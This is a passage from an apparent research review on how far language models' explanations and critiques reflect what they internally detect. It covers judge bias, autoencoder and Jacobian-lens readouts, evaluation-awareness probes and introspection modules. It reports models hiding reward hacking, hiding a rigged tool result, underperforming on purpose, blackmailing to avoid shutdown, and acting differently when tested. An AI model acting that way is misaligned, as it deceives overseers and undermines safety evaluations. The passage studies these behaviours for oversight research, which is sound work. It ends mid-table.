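*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) applied the test to models acting as judges. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the better response in each of 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of stories, and gave a brief reason for each choice. Each response had a false label giving its source or date. GPT-4o chose the first factual answer 72% of the time when it was labelled 2025 and the second 1950, but 42% of the time when the labels were swapped. Gemini chose the first story 83% of the time when it was labelled as written by a human and the second as written by a language model, and 61% of the time when the labels were swapped. Neither model ever mentioned a label in its reasons.

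GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 fewer times out of 100 when the date labels were swapped, so the labels must have changed its verdict in at least 30 pairs. A complete account would have mentioned the dates in at least 30% of the reasons. The reasons it did give, such as clarity, may still have been sound, since the quality of the answers could also have mattered.

Marioriyad and colleagues found in a later study of six judges that some did mention the labels, but not reliably. The table shows how much the judges' choice of the first response shifted when the labels were swapped, and how often their rationales mentioned the labels.

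| Judge | Task | Label | Shift (points) | Rationales mentioning the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | Date | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Stories | Author's education | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Factual answers | Date | 32 | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Factual answers | Date | 37 | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | Factual answers | Author's ethnicity | 3 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Factual answers | Author's ethnicity | 0 | 25% |

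The accounts in the first two rows are clearly incomplete. The rows on ethnicity seem to show the opposite error, since the judges often mentioned a label that hardly affected their choices overall. But those mentions may not be false claims, because the count includes any rationale that calls the author's ethnicity irrelevant, and opposite shifts on different pairs may have canceled out.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) measured how source labels change the wording of explanations, not whether the explanations mention the labels. Five small open models judged two paraphrases of the same summary, one labeled as the work of a language model and the other as the output of an older extraction method. When the judges first saw the labels swapped and were then told the correct ones, they changed 76 to 85% of their verdicts. Being told about the error may itself have prompted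 some of these changes. When the judges saw swapped labels without a correction, their verdicts barely moved in the direction the labels favored.

Even when a verdict stayed the same, adding labels changed the explanation by about .75 to .81 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is weak evidence that the judges were inventing reasons to fit the labels, because any change to a prompt can change the wording of the reply. Tapwal and colleagues also scored whether each explanation was closer in meaning to a description of the label-favored side or of the other side. A score of .50 would mean no leaning either way, and the highest score was about .43.

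All of these judge models are small or dated, so the rates may not hold for current ones. The tests also depended on what the judges volunteered in a few sentences. As Nisbett and Wilson did with their shoppers, researchers could ask the judges afterward whether the date had affected their choice. The answers would show whether the judges deny the influence or had just left it out.

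## Reading what a model represents but does not say

A judge model that favors answers dated 2025 without mentioning the date might also deny, when asked, that the date influenced it. Researchers can examine its activations instead of relying on its explanation, but they wouldn't train a probe for dates unless they already suspected that dates mattered. In 2026, Anthropic published two methods for turning activations into text. Unlike a probe, neither method needs labels or a question chosen in advance.

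### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, describes an activation in a few short paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a single activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, rebuilds the activation from the description alone. Leaving out important information makes the rebuilt activation less accurate, so training both copies to reduce the error should lead the verbalizer to include that information.

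The loss is the average squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one:

L = E[‖h − R(z)‖²]

Here h is the activation, z is the verbalizer's description of it, and R(z) is the reconstructor's attempt. The share of variance recovered compares this loss with the error from always guessing the average activation, h̄:

share recovered = 1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²]

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor reduces it to 0.15, the share of error removed is 0.70. The NLAs in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

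The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for a smaller reconstruction error. Untrained copies wrote nonsense when given an activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained them on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of texts cut off at random points. This initial training alone typically recovered 30 to 40% of the variance.

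The loss doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The reconstructor recovered only slightly less, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

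In another test, a system prompt gave Claude Opus 4.6 a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. The model almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its activations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two activations to the model's own activation at one token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, so the description had captured something the model was using. However, the setup is fragile, and the experiment does not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

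One case from the audit before Opus 4.6's release closely resembles a missing critique. Testers gave the model an arithmetic problem and a tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning that the tool had disagreed. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and they referred to incorrectness and deception at the token where it gave its answer. A separate method, which traces how internal features contribute to an output, confirmed the early calculation. The model had apparently registered the fault but didn't report it. The system prompt may have encouraged this omission by describing tool outputs as hidden from the user, although it also instructed the model to report results accurately.

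### Unspoken awareness of a test

Safety tests are informative only if models behave in them as they would in real use. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual, and testers will miss this if the model doesn't voice its suspicion.

To measure unverbalized evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each transcript and generated a description at each token. Another model then graded whether each description referred to a test. They flagged a transcript if at least one description did. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

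One evaluation checks whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files. Anthropic's research summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that the descriptions showed awareness of being tested 16% of the time in this evaluation, although the model never voiced it. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of coding problems, and less than 1% on real claude.ai conversations from users who had agreed to share their data for training. It exceeded 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test.

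Flagging a transcript for one positive description in 50 makes the measure prone to false alarms. If the grader wrongly flagged 0.5% of descriptions at random, it would flag 22% of transcripts. False alarms were much rarer than that in the real conversations, but they could be more common on text that resembles an exam. The measure also combines different kinds of awareness. Some descriptions of SWE-bench transcripts name the benchmark, and recognizing a familiar set of problems isn't the same as suspecting a safety test.

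The researchers could not directly check what Opus 4.6 believed, so they tested whether the measure changed when the belief should have. Adding a pattern associated with testing to the model's activations raised the measured rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting the pattern lowered it. They also rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like everyday requests. The rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were within noise.

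These results support comparisons between tests, but a rate of 16% doesn't mean the model believed it was being tested 16% of the time. The measure can also miss awareness that the model states openly. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown, the descriptions revealed awareness less often than the model's own words did. A sample of fifty tokens can easily miss one passage in a reply of several thousand, but even the descriptions at tokens next to the stated suspicion didn't mention it.

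### Descriptions that sound right and are false

Invented details, or confabulations, are common in NLA descriptions. For a rhyme about a carrot and a rabbit, one description included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which is not in the text. Confabulations did not become rarer as training improved the reconstructions.

A false detail can survive training because it may still help the reconstructor. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage never mentions. Naming a source on the same subject probably still brings the rebuilt activation closer to the original, even if it is the wrong source. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting false claims related to the text hurt the reconstruction more than deleting unrelated false claims, and that deleting true claims hurt it most. These differences were too noisy to show whether any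 single claim was true.

They therefore recommend trusting themes over details, because broad claims about a text were more often correct than specific ones. Claims that appeared in the descriptions of several neighboring tokens were also more likely to be true than claims that appeared once.

All these checks used claims about the text, which a reader can verify. Claims about what the model is thinking need other evidence. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message written in English. The descriptions suggested that it had taken the user for a Russian speaker, even before the message mentioned vodka. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data and later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

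Another way around the missing ground truth is to train a model to hide something the researchers already know. In one test, researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to hide this. Anthropic reports that an automated investigator with an NLA discovered the motive 12 to 15% of the time without seeing the training data. That success rate is low, but it was less than 3% when the investigator had only other tools.

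### Words the model is disposed to say

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026, produces a list of single words instead of a description. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, designed it to find what an activation disposes a model to say, either immediately or later. It works in four steps:

1. Take the activation at one layer and one token, and calculate how a tiny change in it would affect the final layer at that token and every later one. The table of these effects is called a Jacobian.
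2. Average the tables over many tokens and 1,000 texts. This gives one matrix, J, for each layer.
3. Multiply a new activation by J, which estimates its typical effect on the final layer.
4. Convert the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary, using the model's own output step, and read off the highest.

In symbols:

J = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t], for all t′ ≥ t

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J·h))

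Here t is the token where the activation occurs, t′ is that token or a later one, and W is the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into word scores. An activation might promote a word in a single text for reasons specific to that text, so averaging over many texts keeps only its general tendency to make the model output that word. A probe can find information that has no such link to the model's output.

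One of the paper's first examples is a piece of code with a bug: it deletes entries from a dictionary while looping over it. As Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the code, the words from the lens showed that the model had detected the bug. An extension of the method, which produces phrases, gave more detail in Claude Haiku 4.5. Just before the function's last line, the phrases included "delete keys while iterating" and "TypeError: dictionary changed". When Haiku 4.5 continued the text from there, it wrote only the return statement.

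These phrases come close to a critique because someone could check them against the code. They also contain a mistake, since Python calls this a RuntimeError. The example doesn't demonstrate a CD gap because there is no critique from the model to compare with the phrases.

### What is available for report

Gurnee and colleagues claim that a model can report only a small part of what it represents. To test this, they split each activation into two parts. The first part is the closest approximation they can make by combining a few of the lens's word directions, usually no more than 25. They call the set of all such combinations the J-space. The second part is the remainder, which accounts for at least 90% of the variance in a typical activation.

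In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 selected an item in a category, such as a sport, and then named it. When the researchers replaced the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model answered "rugby". They then divided each concept's full representation into two parts and swapped each part separately. The part in the J-space held only 6 to 7% of the variance, but swapping it put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest at the same strength. The effect of swapping the rest disappeared when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

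The same part also matters for reasoning that the model never writes down. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answers 8. When the researchers swap the unspoken concept "spider" for "ant", it answers 6. Across 90 such questions, swapping the J-space part of the unspoken concept changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest of the concept did so in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers held the J-space part fixed.

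Other abilities did not depend on the J-space in this way. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in one language and swapped that language's direction for another's, for example Spanish for French. The model then reported that a Spanish passage was in French, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish text. The results were similar across eight passages.

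The same division appeared with line lengths. When the model continued a text with regular line breaks, it broke its own lines at about the right place, but no line length appeared among the lens's words. When asked for the length of a line, the model answered 46, and numbers did appear among the lens's words. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the reported length to 65 but did not move the line breaks.

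Removing the ten strongest word directions at each token made summarizing, translating and reasoning in several steps much worse. It barely affected judging sentiment, judging whether a sentence was grammatical or answering multiple-choice questions.

This could be how a CD gap arises. Many verdicts resemble the classification tasks the model could still do, while a critique requires it to put a specific fault into words. The experiments don't establish this, because Gurnee and colleagues never compared verdicts with critiques of the same items. The test with the interrupting sentence also doesn't show that detection bypasses the J-space. The swap changed only the name of the language, and the model's "yes" could have depended on other words.

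### How far to trust the lens

The lens can only output single tokens, and many faults don't have a one-token name. Even "blackmail" appears only as "black". Gurnee and colleagues built two extensions. One covers about 12,700 common words, including longer ones, but sometimes jumps ahead to the model's final answer. The other produces phrases but requires training additional models. A list of words also doesn't show how they are related, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a correct thought or a confused one.

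The limited vocabulary also weakens the claim that most processing lies outside the J-space, because a concept without a one-token name may fall outside it even if the model can easily report that concept. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this problem with small numbers, for which swaps mostly failed. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or its representations of them may not match the lens's directions. The word directions together also typically span the whole activation space, so the size of the reportable part depends partly on how many words the researchers allow at once.

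Critics could also fairly object that the method partly guarantees the result of the sports experiment, because a search for dispositions to speak will find representations connected with speech. But that doesn't explain why the same directions represent the spider that the model doesn't mention, or why they have so little effect on line breaks.

The results of both methods depend on the layer. In roughly the first third of a model, the lens gives mostly noise, and in the last few layers it gives the next word. An NLA reads only the layer researchers trained it on. In the model with the hidden motive, the output of an NLA for a layer just before the midpoint included references to the scoring system, while the output of one for a layer two-thirds of the way through included only particular habits the system was supposed to reward.

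The two methods agree fairly well on evaluation awareness. In a set of audit transcripts, a simple score based on how highly the lens ranked "fictional" and "simulation" at the start of Opus 4.6's replies separated the positions that the NLA had flagged from others with an AUC of .85. Agreement between two imperfect methods can't show that either is correct, but an experiment in the blackmail scenario gives better evidence. Sonnet 4.5 said it was in a test in 71% of its runs and never attempted blackmail. After Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it said so in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 7%. The directions therefore affected the model's behavior, but removing "fake" may also make a model less suspicious in general, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of believing it is in a test.

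The methods disagreed on the message that received a Russian reply. At the tokens before "vodka", the NLA's descriptions already mentioned Russian, while the lens produced no words specific to Russian. The faulty training data support the NLA's descriptions, but they don't prove that the model represented Russian in particular that early.

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, in which information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared space that many separate brain processes can read. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, responded at Anthropic's invitation in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They call the finding a landmark but list several differences from the brain. The brain sustains its workspace through feedback loops, whereas a language model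 processes each token in a single pass. In their first draft, they also objected that 25 concepts at once is far more than the three or four that people can hold in working memory. Anthropic's later analyses suggested that many of the 25 are facets of one idea. When the model read unrelated words, only about six concepts were present at a time.

Butlin and colleagues, in the same collection, regard the results as the most significant evidence of consciousness so far from research on the inner workings of language models. They remain very uncertain whether models have experiences, and they doubt parts of the case for a workspace. The finding that a model can use information without having it in a form it can report matters more for measuring a CD gap than whether the mechanism is called a workspace.

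### Adding the methods to a measured gap

Neither method has yet been used in a CD gap measurement, but both could help examine the rejections that a model fails to explain. Suppose a model rejects 80 flawed proofs and names the real flaw in 55 of them. For the other 25, and for 25 sound twins, the researcher generates NLA descriptions at the verdict and grades them by the same rule as the critiques.

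If the descriptions name the flaw for 15 of the 25 flawed proofs and 5 of the 25 sound ones, the guessing correction gives (.60 − .20) / (1 − .20), or .50. This would suggest that in about half of the unexplained rejections, the activations contain the flaw in a form that a language model can put into words. The verbalizer might still have inferred the flaw from other information in the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think such inference is less likely here than when a model answers a follow-up question with the whole text in view, but they can't rule it out.

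The other half would remain unexplained. An NLA recovers only part of the variance at one layer, so a flaw missing from its description may still be present in the model.

The lens is better suited than an NLA to screening many items because it needs one matrix multiplication per layer. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation and becomes impractical on transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. With the lens, the researcher could compare how highly words for the flaw, such as "circular" or "undefined", rank on each flawed proof and its sound twin.

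She should do this once while the model gives a verdict and again while it writes a critique, because the lens's results depend on what the model is asked. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 for the next word of a passage, it correctly supplied an adjective, but "adjective" never appeared among the lens's top words. When they asked what part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared among them at three points in the same passage. A fault that is missing from the lens during a verdict may appear when someone asks the model to explain.

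## Telling inability from unwillingness

A model that can't name a fault and a model that won't can both write "I see nothing wrong with this proof." The probabilities behind the text may not separate them either. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) compared how three small models began their replies to ordinary requests and to requests that called for a refusal. The ordinary requests whose replies began most like refusals were mostly ones the models couldn't carry out because something was missing, such as "Translate the sentence below into Japanese" with no sentence below it.

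To tell inability from unwillingness, a researcher has to change something and see whether the missing explanation appears. In this section, a model is unwilling if it would give the explanation once its reasons for silence were removed, without any new information or skill. The term doesn't imply that the model has feelings or a plan. The tests below are ordered roughly from those that need the fewest resources to those that need the most.

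| Test | If the model succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ask directly for the reason | It can state the reason now | It may lack the reason or be keeping it back |
| Offer the true reason among false ones | It can recognize the reason | Inability is more likely |
| Hand over the criterion and ask for a verdict | It can apply the criterion when told | It can't detect this fault |
| Supply worked examples | It may not have known what sort of answer to give | The form of the answer was not the main obstacle |
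| Remove reasons to stay silent | Something in the situation had kept it quiet | Those reasons were not the cause |
| Train it briefly on accurate reports about other cases | The ability was probably close to the surface | The training was too weak, or there was nothing to report |
| Look for the information in its activations | The information is present | This method did not find it |

### Asking and offering the answer

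Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested direct questions in cases where they had planted the true reason for the model's answer. They asked three open reasoning models for 50 lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had one item that the models almost always included, such as Albert Einstein. The researchers then inserted a passage into the model's reasoning with an instruction to leave Einstein out because he was human and the model hated humans. The models dropped the expected item in 74 to 92% of their answers.

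When Hao and colleagues asked why the item was missing, the models gave the planted reason in only 1.0% to 17.9% of replies. They often invented another, such as wanting to cover a wider range of fields. These rates are slightly too low, because the researchers seem to have asked even when the model had kept the item. A wrong answer doesn't show whether the model had lost track of its reason or was hiding it.

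Offering the true reason as an option makes the task easier, as it did for the people who could recognize their own judgment policies but not state them. Suppose a model has rejected 40 flawed proofs without naming the flaw. For each proof, the researcher lists the real flaw and three plausible false ones, and the model picks the real one 28 times. Guessing would get 10 right on average, so the share corrected for guessing is (.70 − .25) / (1 − .25), or .60.

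The model may not have detected these flaws before it saw the list, which gives it four specific things to check. A useful control is to offer the same kind of list for flawed proofs that the model had accepted. If it picks the real flaw just as often for those proofs, its success is no evidence of why it rejected the others.

### Handing over the criterion

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) applies the criterion test to 718 simulated conversations with users in a suicide or self-harm crisis. For each conversation, a clinician finalized a list of weighted criteria for a good reply, such as directing the user to a suitable crisis service, and a reference reply that meets them. In 35.3% of the cases where a model met every criterion for recognizing the crisis, it missed at least one for connecting the user with help, although most of those conversations still included some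 route to human help.

To find out whether the models could have done better, Rein and colleagues tested 22 of them on 120 of the conversations. This gave 3,922 criterion units, each representing one model's failure on one criterion. They showed the model its own reply and the clinician's, unlabeled and in random order, and asked which was the better message to send. Separately, they showed it the same pair with the missed criterion and asked which reply met that criterion. The table breaks down the weight the models had lost by how they answered the two questions.

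| Result | Share of lost weight |
|---|---|
| Preferred the clinician's reply and named what its own lacked | 7.1% |
| Preferred the clinician's reply without naming what its own lacked | 3.9% |
| Identified the reply that met the criterion but did not prefer it | 85.0% |
| Could not identify the reply that met the criterion | 4.1% |

The 85.0% reflects a difference in standards between the models and the clinicians, not inability or unwillingness. The models could apply the criterion, and nothing stopped them from choosing the reply that met it, but they rated the other reply higher. Some defended the omission outright, in 39.4% of their explanations for criteria about getting help but only 5.3% for criteria about compassion. The same can happen with critiques, when the researcher's answer key lists a slip that a model treats as too minor to mention.

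The 85.0% figure is probably too high. Rein and colleagues treat it as an upper bound because the models partly disliked the style of the clinicians' replies. When another model's reply met the criterion, they chose it over their own 34.0% of the time, compared with 10.4% for the clinician's reply. They also tended to favor longer replies, but length can't explain most of the result, since they still chose their own reply in 92.8% of pairs of similar length.

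The 4.1%, on the other hand, may be too low. A model that can't apply a criterion will still pick the right one of two replies half the time, so the other rows may include a similar share of lucky guesses. The split also leaves out one model that often could not tell a deliberately weak reply from the clinician's, and 6% of the units, mostly because the answers were unstable.

Rein and colleagues stress that the test doesn't show why the original replies omitted anything, or whose standard is clinically right. Choosing between two finished replies is also easier than writing one. In 300 conversations where a model had preferred the clinician's reply and named what its own reply lacked, the researchers gave the model its explanation and asked for a new reply. The new reply met the criterion only 53.2% of the time, so a model can agree with a standard and identify what is missing but still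 fail to supply it.

### Examples, reasons for silence and brief training

Worked examples show the model what a good explanation looks like, using other items with other faults. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren et al., 2026) uses simple mathematical models to show why quick improvement is hard to interpret. Learning the format of an answer produces an early gain that is separate from any gain in ability, and a model can learn a lot about which rule applies from a single example. A researcher can check for the first effect by including examples whose explanations belong to different items, since these show the format but not how to find a fault.

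An experimenter can remove a model's reasons for silence by adding a box to a form, lifting a length limit or telling the model that it won't be marked down for objecting. These changes permit the model to object, but they may also prompt a new check, as the "flawed" option may have done in Yang and Wang's mechanics problems.

A cleaner test keeps the question the same and changes only how awkward the true answer is. Hao and colleagues did this by planting a mild reason instead of the hateful one, for instance that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name.

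| Model | Disclosed the hateful reason | Disclosed the mild reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Qwen3-235B could evidently report a planted reason, so a general inability to do so can't explain why it so rarely reported the hateful one. But the difference doesn't show that it meant to mislead anyone, since it may just have learned to avoid hateful language.

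Brief training goes further because it changes the model. Plunkett and colleagues improved models' reports of their preferences by training them on accurate reports about other characters. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to habits. They trained a different known habit into each of several hundred copies of a model, then trained one small add-on module to make any copy describe its habit when asked. When they tested the module on 56 models that other researchers had trained to have a concerning habit and not to admit it, it produced at least one correct description for 50 of them. Models never revealed two of these habits under direct questioning, but with a version of the module they described them in 22% and 26% of replies. A model's failure to answer a direct question is therefore weak evidence that it can't.

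Shenoy and colleagues think the training mostly released an ability the models already had, rather than teaching them to report their habits. Their reason is that very small changes also worked, and changes this small could hardly have stored the facts about each habit. A minimal module acting on a single layer did 68.9% as well as the full one, and even adding one fixed vector to the activations at one layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports.

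However, the module also produced many false reports. It described deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of replies from two models that underperformed on purpose, and in 15.8% of replies from models that did not. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) tested such a module on seven other hidden behaviors. Its rate of correct reports ranged from zero to 100%, and where the rate was zero, over 95% of its replies described a behavior that the model didn't have. Evaluators should therefore also give the same training to models with no hidden behavior, just as they should give a critic sound proofs.

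Donoway and colleagues offer a way to measure how much a model learned in training, called excess description length:

EDL = Σℓᵢ − n·L

Here ℓᵢ is the number of bits the model needs to predict the i-th training answer just before it learns from it, n is the number of training answers, and L is the average number of bits the trained model needs for a new one. Suppose two models each train on 200 one-word reports and end up needing 0.5 bits per new report. The first needed 150 bits in total to predict its training reports, and the second needed 500. Subtracting 200 × 0.5 = 100 bits from each total shows that the first absorbed 50 bits and the second 400, so the second had much more to learn. A low figure is consistent with training releasing an ability the model already had, but no known threshold separates release from teaching, and some of the bits go into learning the format.

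### Awareness of a test that goes unsaid

Researchers looking for unspoken information in activations have concentrated on evaluation awareness, which the autoencoder descriptions had suggested was more common than models said. Models' answers to direct questions also suggest this. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5% of the time and its successor, Opus 4.6, 45.5%. But without being asked, Opus 4.5 mentioned being evaluated 11.0% of the time and Opus 4.6 only 2.3%. Opus 4.6 may have noticed evaluations more often and mentioned them less, or it may not have considered that it was being evaluated until it was asked.

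In August 2026, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* compared probe scores with the awareness of being evaluated that six open models expressed in their outputs. The probes came from pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described a real user or an evaluation. At its best layer, each model's probe separated benchmark questions from real users' requests with an AUC above .70. Another model rated 3,000 outputs from each of the six for signs of awareness, and at least 93.9% of every model's outputs showed none. The rank correlation between the probe's score and this rating was below .19 at every layer, and in four of the six models a random direction in the activations correlated better with the rating.

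The weak correlation is less informative than it looks because 94% of the ratings are zero. Even a probe that ranked every output with a nonzero rating above every output rated zero would reach a correlation of only about .4. The probe may also have detected that a prompt resembled a benchmark even if the model inferred nothing from the resemblance.

Another result suggests these models could talk about being tested. Pushing the activations toward the evaluation side raised the average awareness rating in three models by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a 0–3 scale. Perhaps the signal is usually too weak to affect what the model says, in which case the model isn't withholding anything.

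Neither the probes nor the questions can be checked against a known answer. To supply one, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a neutral symbol, §, in its answer whenever it recognized an evaluation, without mentioning the evaluation in words. They then tested whether detectors built on the original model, which had never learned what the symbol meant, could predict from earlier activations when § would appear.

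None of the detectors did so reliably. They were ten probes, 22 ways of scoring the Jacobian lens's words, and an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Across four sets of prompts, the best probe had a median AUC of .66, the best lens score .72 and the oracle .63. These figures overstate performance because they come from the versions that did best on these same prompts. On one of the four sets, all three did about as well as guessing. On another, the first word of the prompt alone predicted the symbol with an AUC of .97, so a high score there doesn't require awareness.

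The symbol is an imperfect answer key, though, and it depends strongly on what the model is told. When the prompt said that the conversation was not an evaluation, the symbol appeared less than 1% of the time on every set tested with that statement. Without such a statement, it appeared mostly on prompts that looked like exams. It appeared on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, but on no more than 20% of prompts from any safety test. In tasks that involved tools, it was rare even when the prompt announced an evaluation. Some of the detectors' apparent errors may therefore be errors in the answer key. The results also come from one model, and Donnelly and colleagues did not test autoencoders.

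### When a model "withholds"

Saying that a model withholds information is a stronger claim than saying that it doesn't mention it. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) discuss the evidence needed for the still stronger claim that a model deceives strategically. They give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out to play. The dog may have learned only that whining opens doors, without any idea of what its owner believes. One test is whether the dog changes tactics when its owner is clearly skeptical.

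With models, too, simpler explanations often fit. The behavior may be a trained reflex, or the model may be playing a part that the prompt suggested. The prompt may even have changed what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, it maintained this so firmly that they think it had come to believe it. If so, its false statements about itself were not lies. In another case, a user announced a harmful purpose and asked Gemma 3 27B for a single-letter answer. The model gave a wrong answer, which looked like deception, but it went on to tell the user what it had done.

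Withholding doesn't require an attempt to create a false belief, but the same reasoning suggests four conditions for using the word:

- The model had the information in a usable form when it replied, which researchers can test by altering the activations that carry it.
- It can state this kind of information when nothing discourages it.
- By its own standard, the information belongs in the reply.
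- Its silence depends on who will read the reply or what will follow from it, across many wordings of the prompt.

Hao and colleagues come closest to meeting them. They knew what had caused the omission, and Qwen3-235B could report a planted reason if the reason was mild. They also describe two cases in which DeepSeek-R1, asked about Einstein, privately planned a respectable explanation. In one, it recalled its "personal resentment toward humanity" and added that the user must never know. Smith and colleagues accept openly stated intent as good evidence of deception in current models. But DeepSeek-R1 was continuing a hateful passage that researchers had written in its voice, so it may have been staying in character.

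The other studies meet fewer of the conditions. In DistressBench, the models could usually apply the missing criterion but seldom preferred the reply that met it, so the third condition mostly fails. The August 2026 probes provide only weak evidence, mainly about the first condition. Donnelly and colleagues trained their model to stay silent, so its silence is more like a reflex than a choice. None of these studies varied what the model expects to happen if it speaks up, which researchers would also have to do before calling unspoken evaluation awareness withholding.

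## Training and other ways to narrow the gap

Suppose a doctor says that a patient's occupation doesn't affect her prescribing, but her captured weights show that it does. She can close the gap between her account and her decisions either by admitting the influence or by no longer using occupation to decide. Only admitting it corrects her account, and neither change guarantees better prescriptions.

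### Feedback for judges

One way to try to narrow the gap is to show people the weights captured from their own decisions. Psychologists call this cognitive feedback and distinguish it from task information, which shows how the cues relate to the truth. Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues (1992), in *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*, had 133 students predict how many games baseball teams would win. A week later, the students received one kind of feedback, a combination or none, and repeated the task. Those who received task information predicted better than those who received no feedback. Seeing their own weights did not improve students' predictions, either alone or in addition to task information.

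Karelaia and Hogarth reached the same conclusion from studies of learning over many trials. A combined measure of matching and consistency rose by 0.35 when judges received task information and by 0.28 when they received no feedback. Cognitive feedback had no detectable benefit once Karelaia and Hogarth adjusted for the judges' starting levels and the features of the task. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) reviewed 607 effects and found that feedback in general improved performance by an average of 0.41 standard deviations, but more than a third of the interventions made it worse.

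All of these results concern accuracy. They don't show whether feedback makes a judge's account truer. A test of that could easily mislead, because a doctor who has just read a chart of her weights can repeat it, and a model with its captured weights in the prompt could do the same. A fair test would capture the weights again on new cases, since the feedback may have changed them, and ask for the account in a conversation that doesn't include the earlier weights.

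### Replacing the judge

A more drastic remedy is to replace the judge with an equation fitted to the judge's past decisions. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested this on 29 clinical psychologists who had judged from a personality questionnaire whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated at .28 with the actual diagnoses, and the typical equation's predictions at .31. The gain was small but consistent, with 86% of the equations beating the psychologist they were fitted to. When Goldberg fitted the equations to a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, 72% still beat their psychologist.

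By the lens model equation, the gain is what the judge loses through inconsistency, minus anything valid that a weighted sum can't express:

gain = G·R_e·(1 − R_s) − C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²)

With Goldberg's averages, the first term is .68 × .46 × .23, or .072, and the second is .08 × .89 × .64, or .046. The difference is .026, close to the .028 he observed.

Averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings did better still, at .35. Fitting an equation to the average did not improve on this (.33), because averaging had already removed most of the noise. Repeated verdicts from one language model would be a poor substitute for such a panel, since they share that model's biases, but averaging verdicts from several different models comes closer.

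In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) tested whether these equations succeed because the judges had good policies but applied them badly. He gave the cues random weights, fixing only their direction. The table shows how well each method's predictions correlated with the truth in five tasks.

| Task | Judges | Judges' equations | Random weights | Equal weights |
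|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 |
| Student grades, judged in Illinois | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 |
| Student grades, judged in Oregon | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 |
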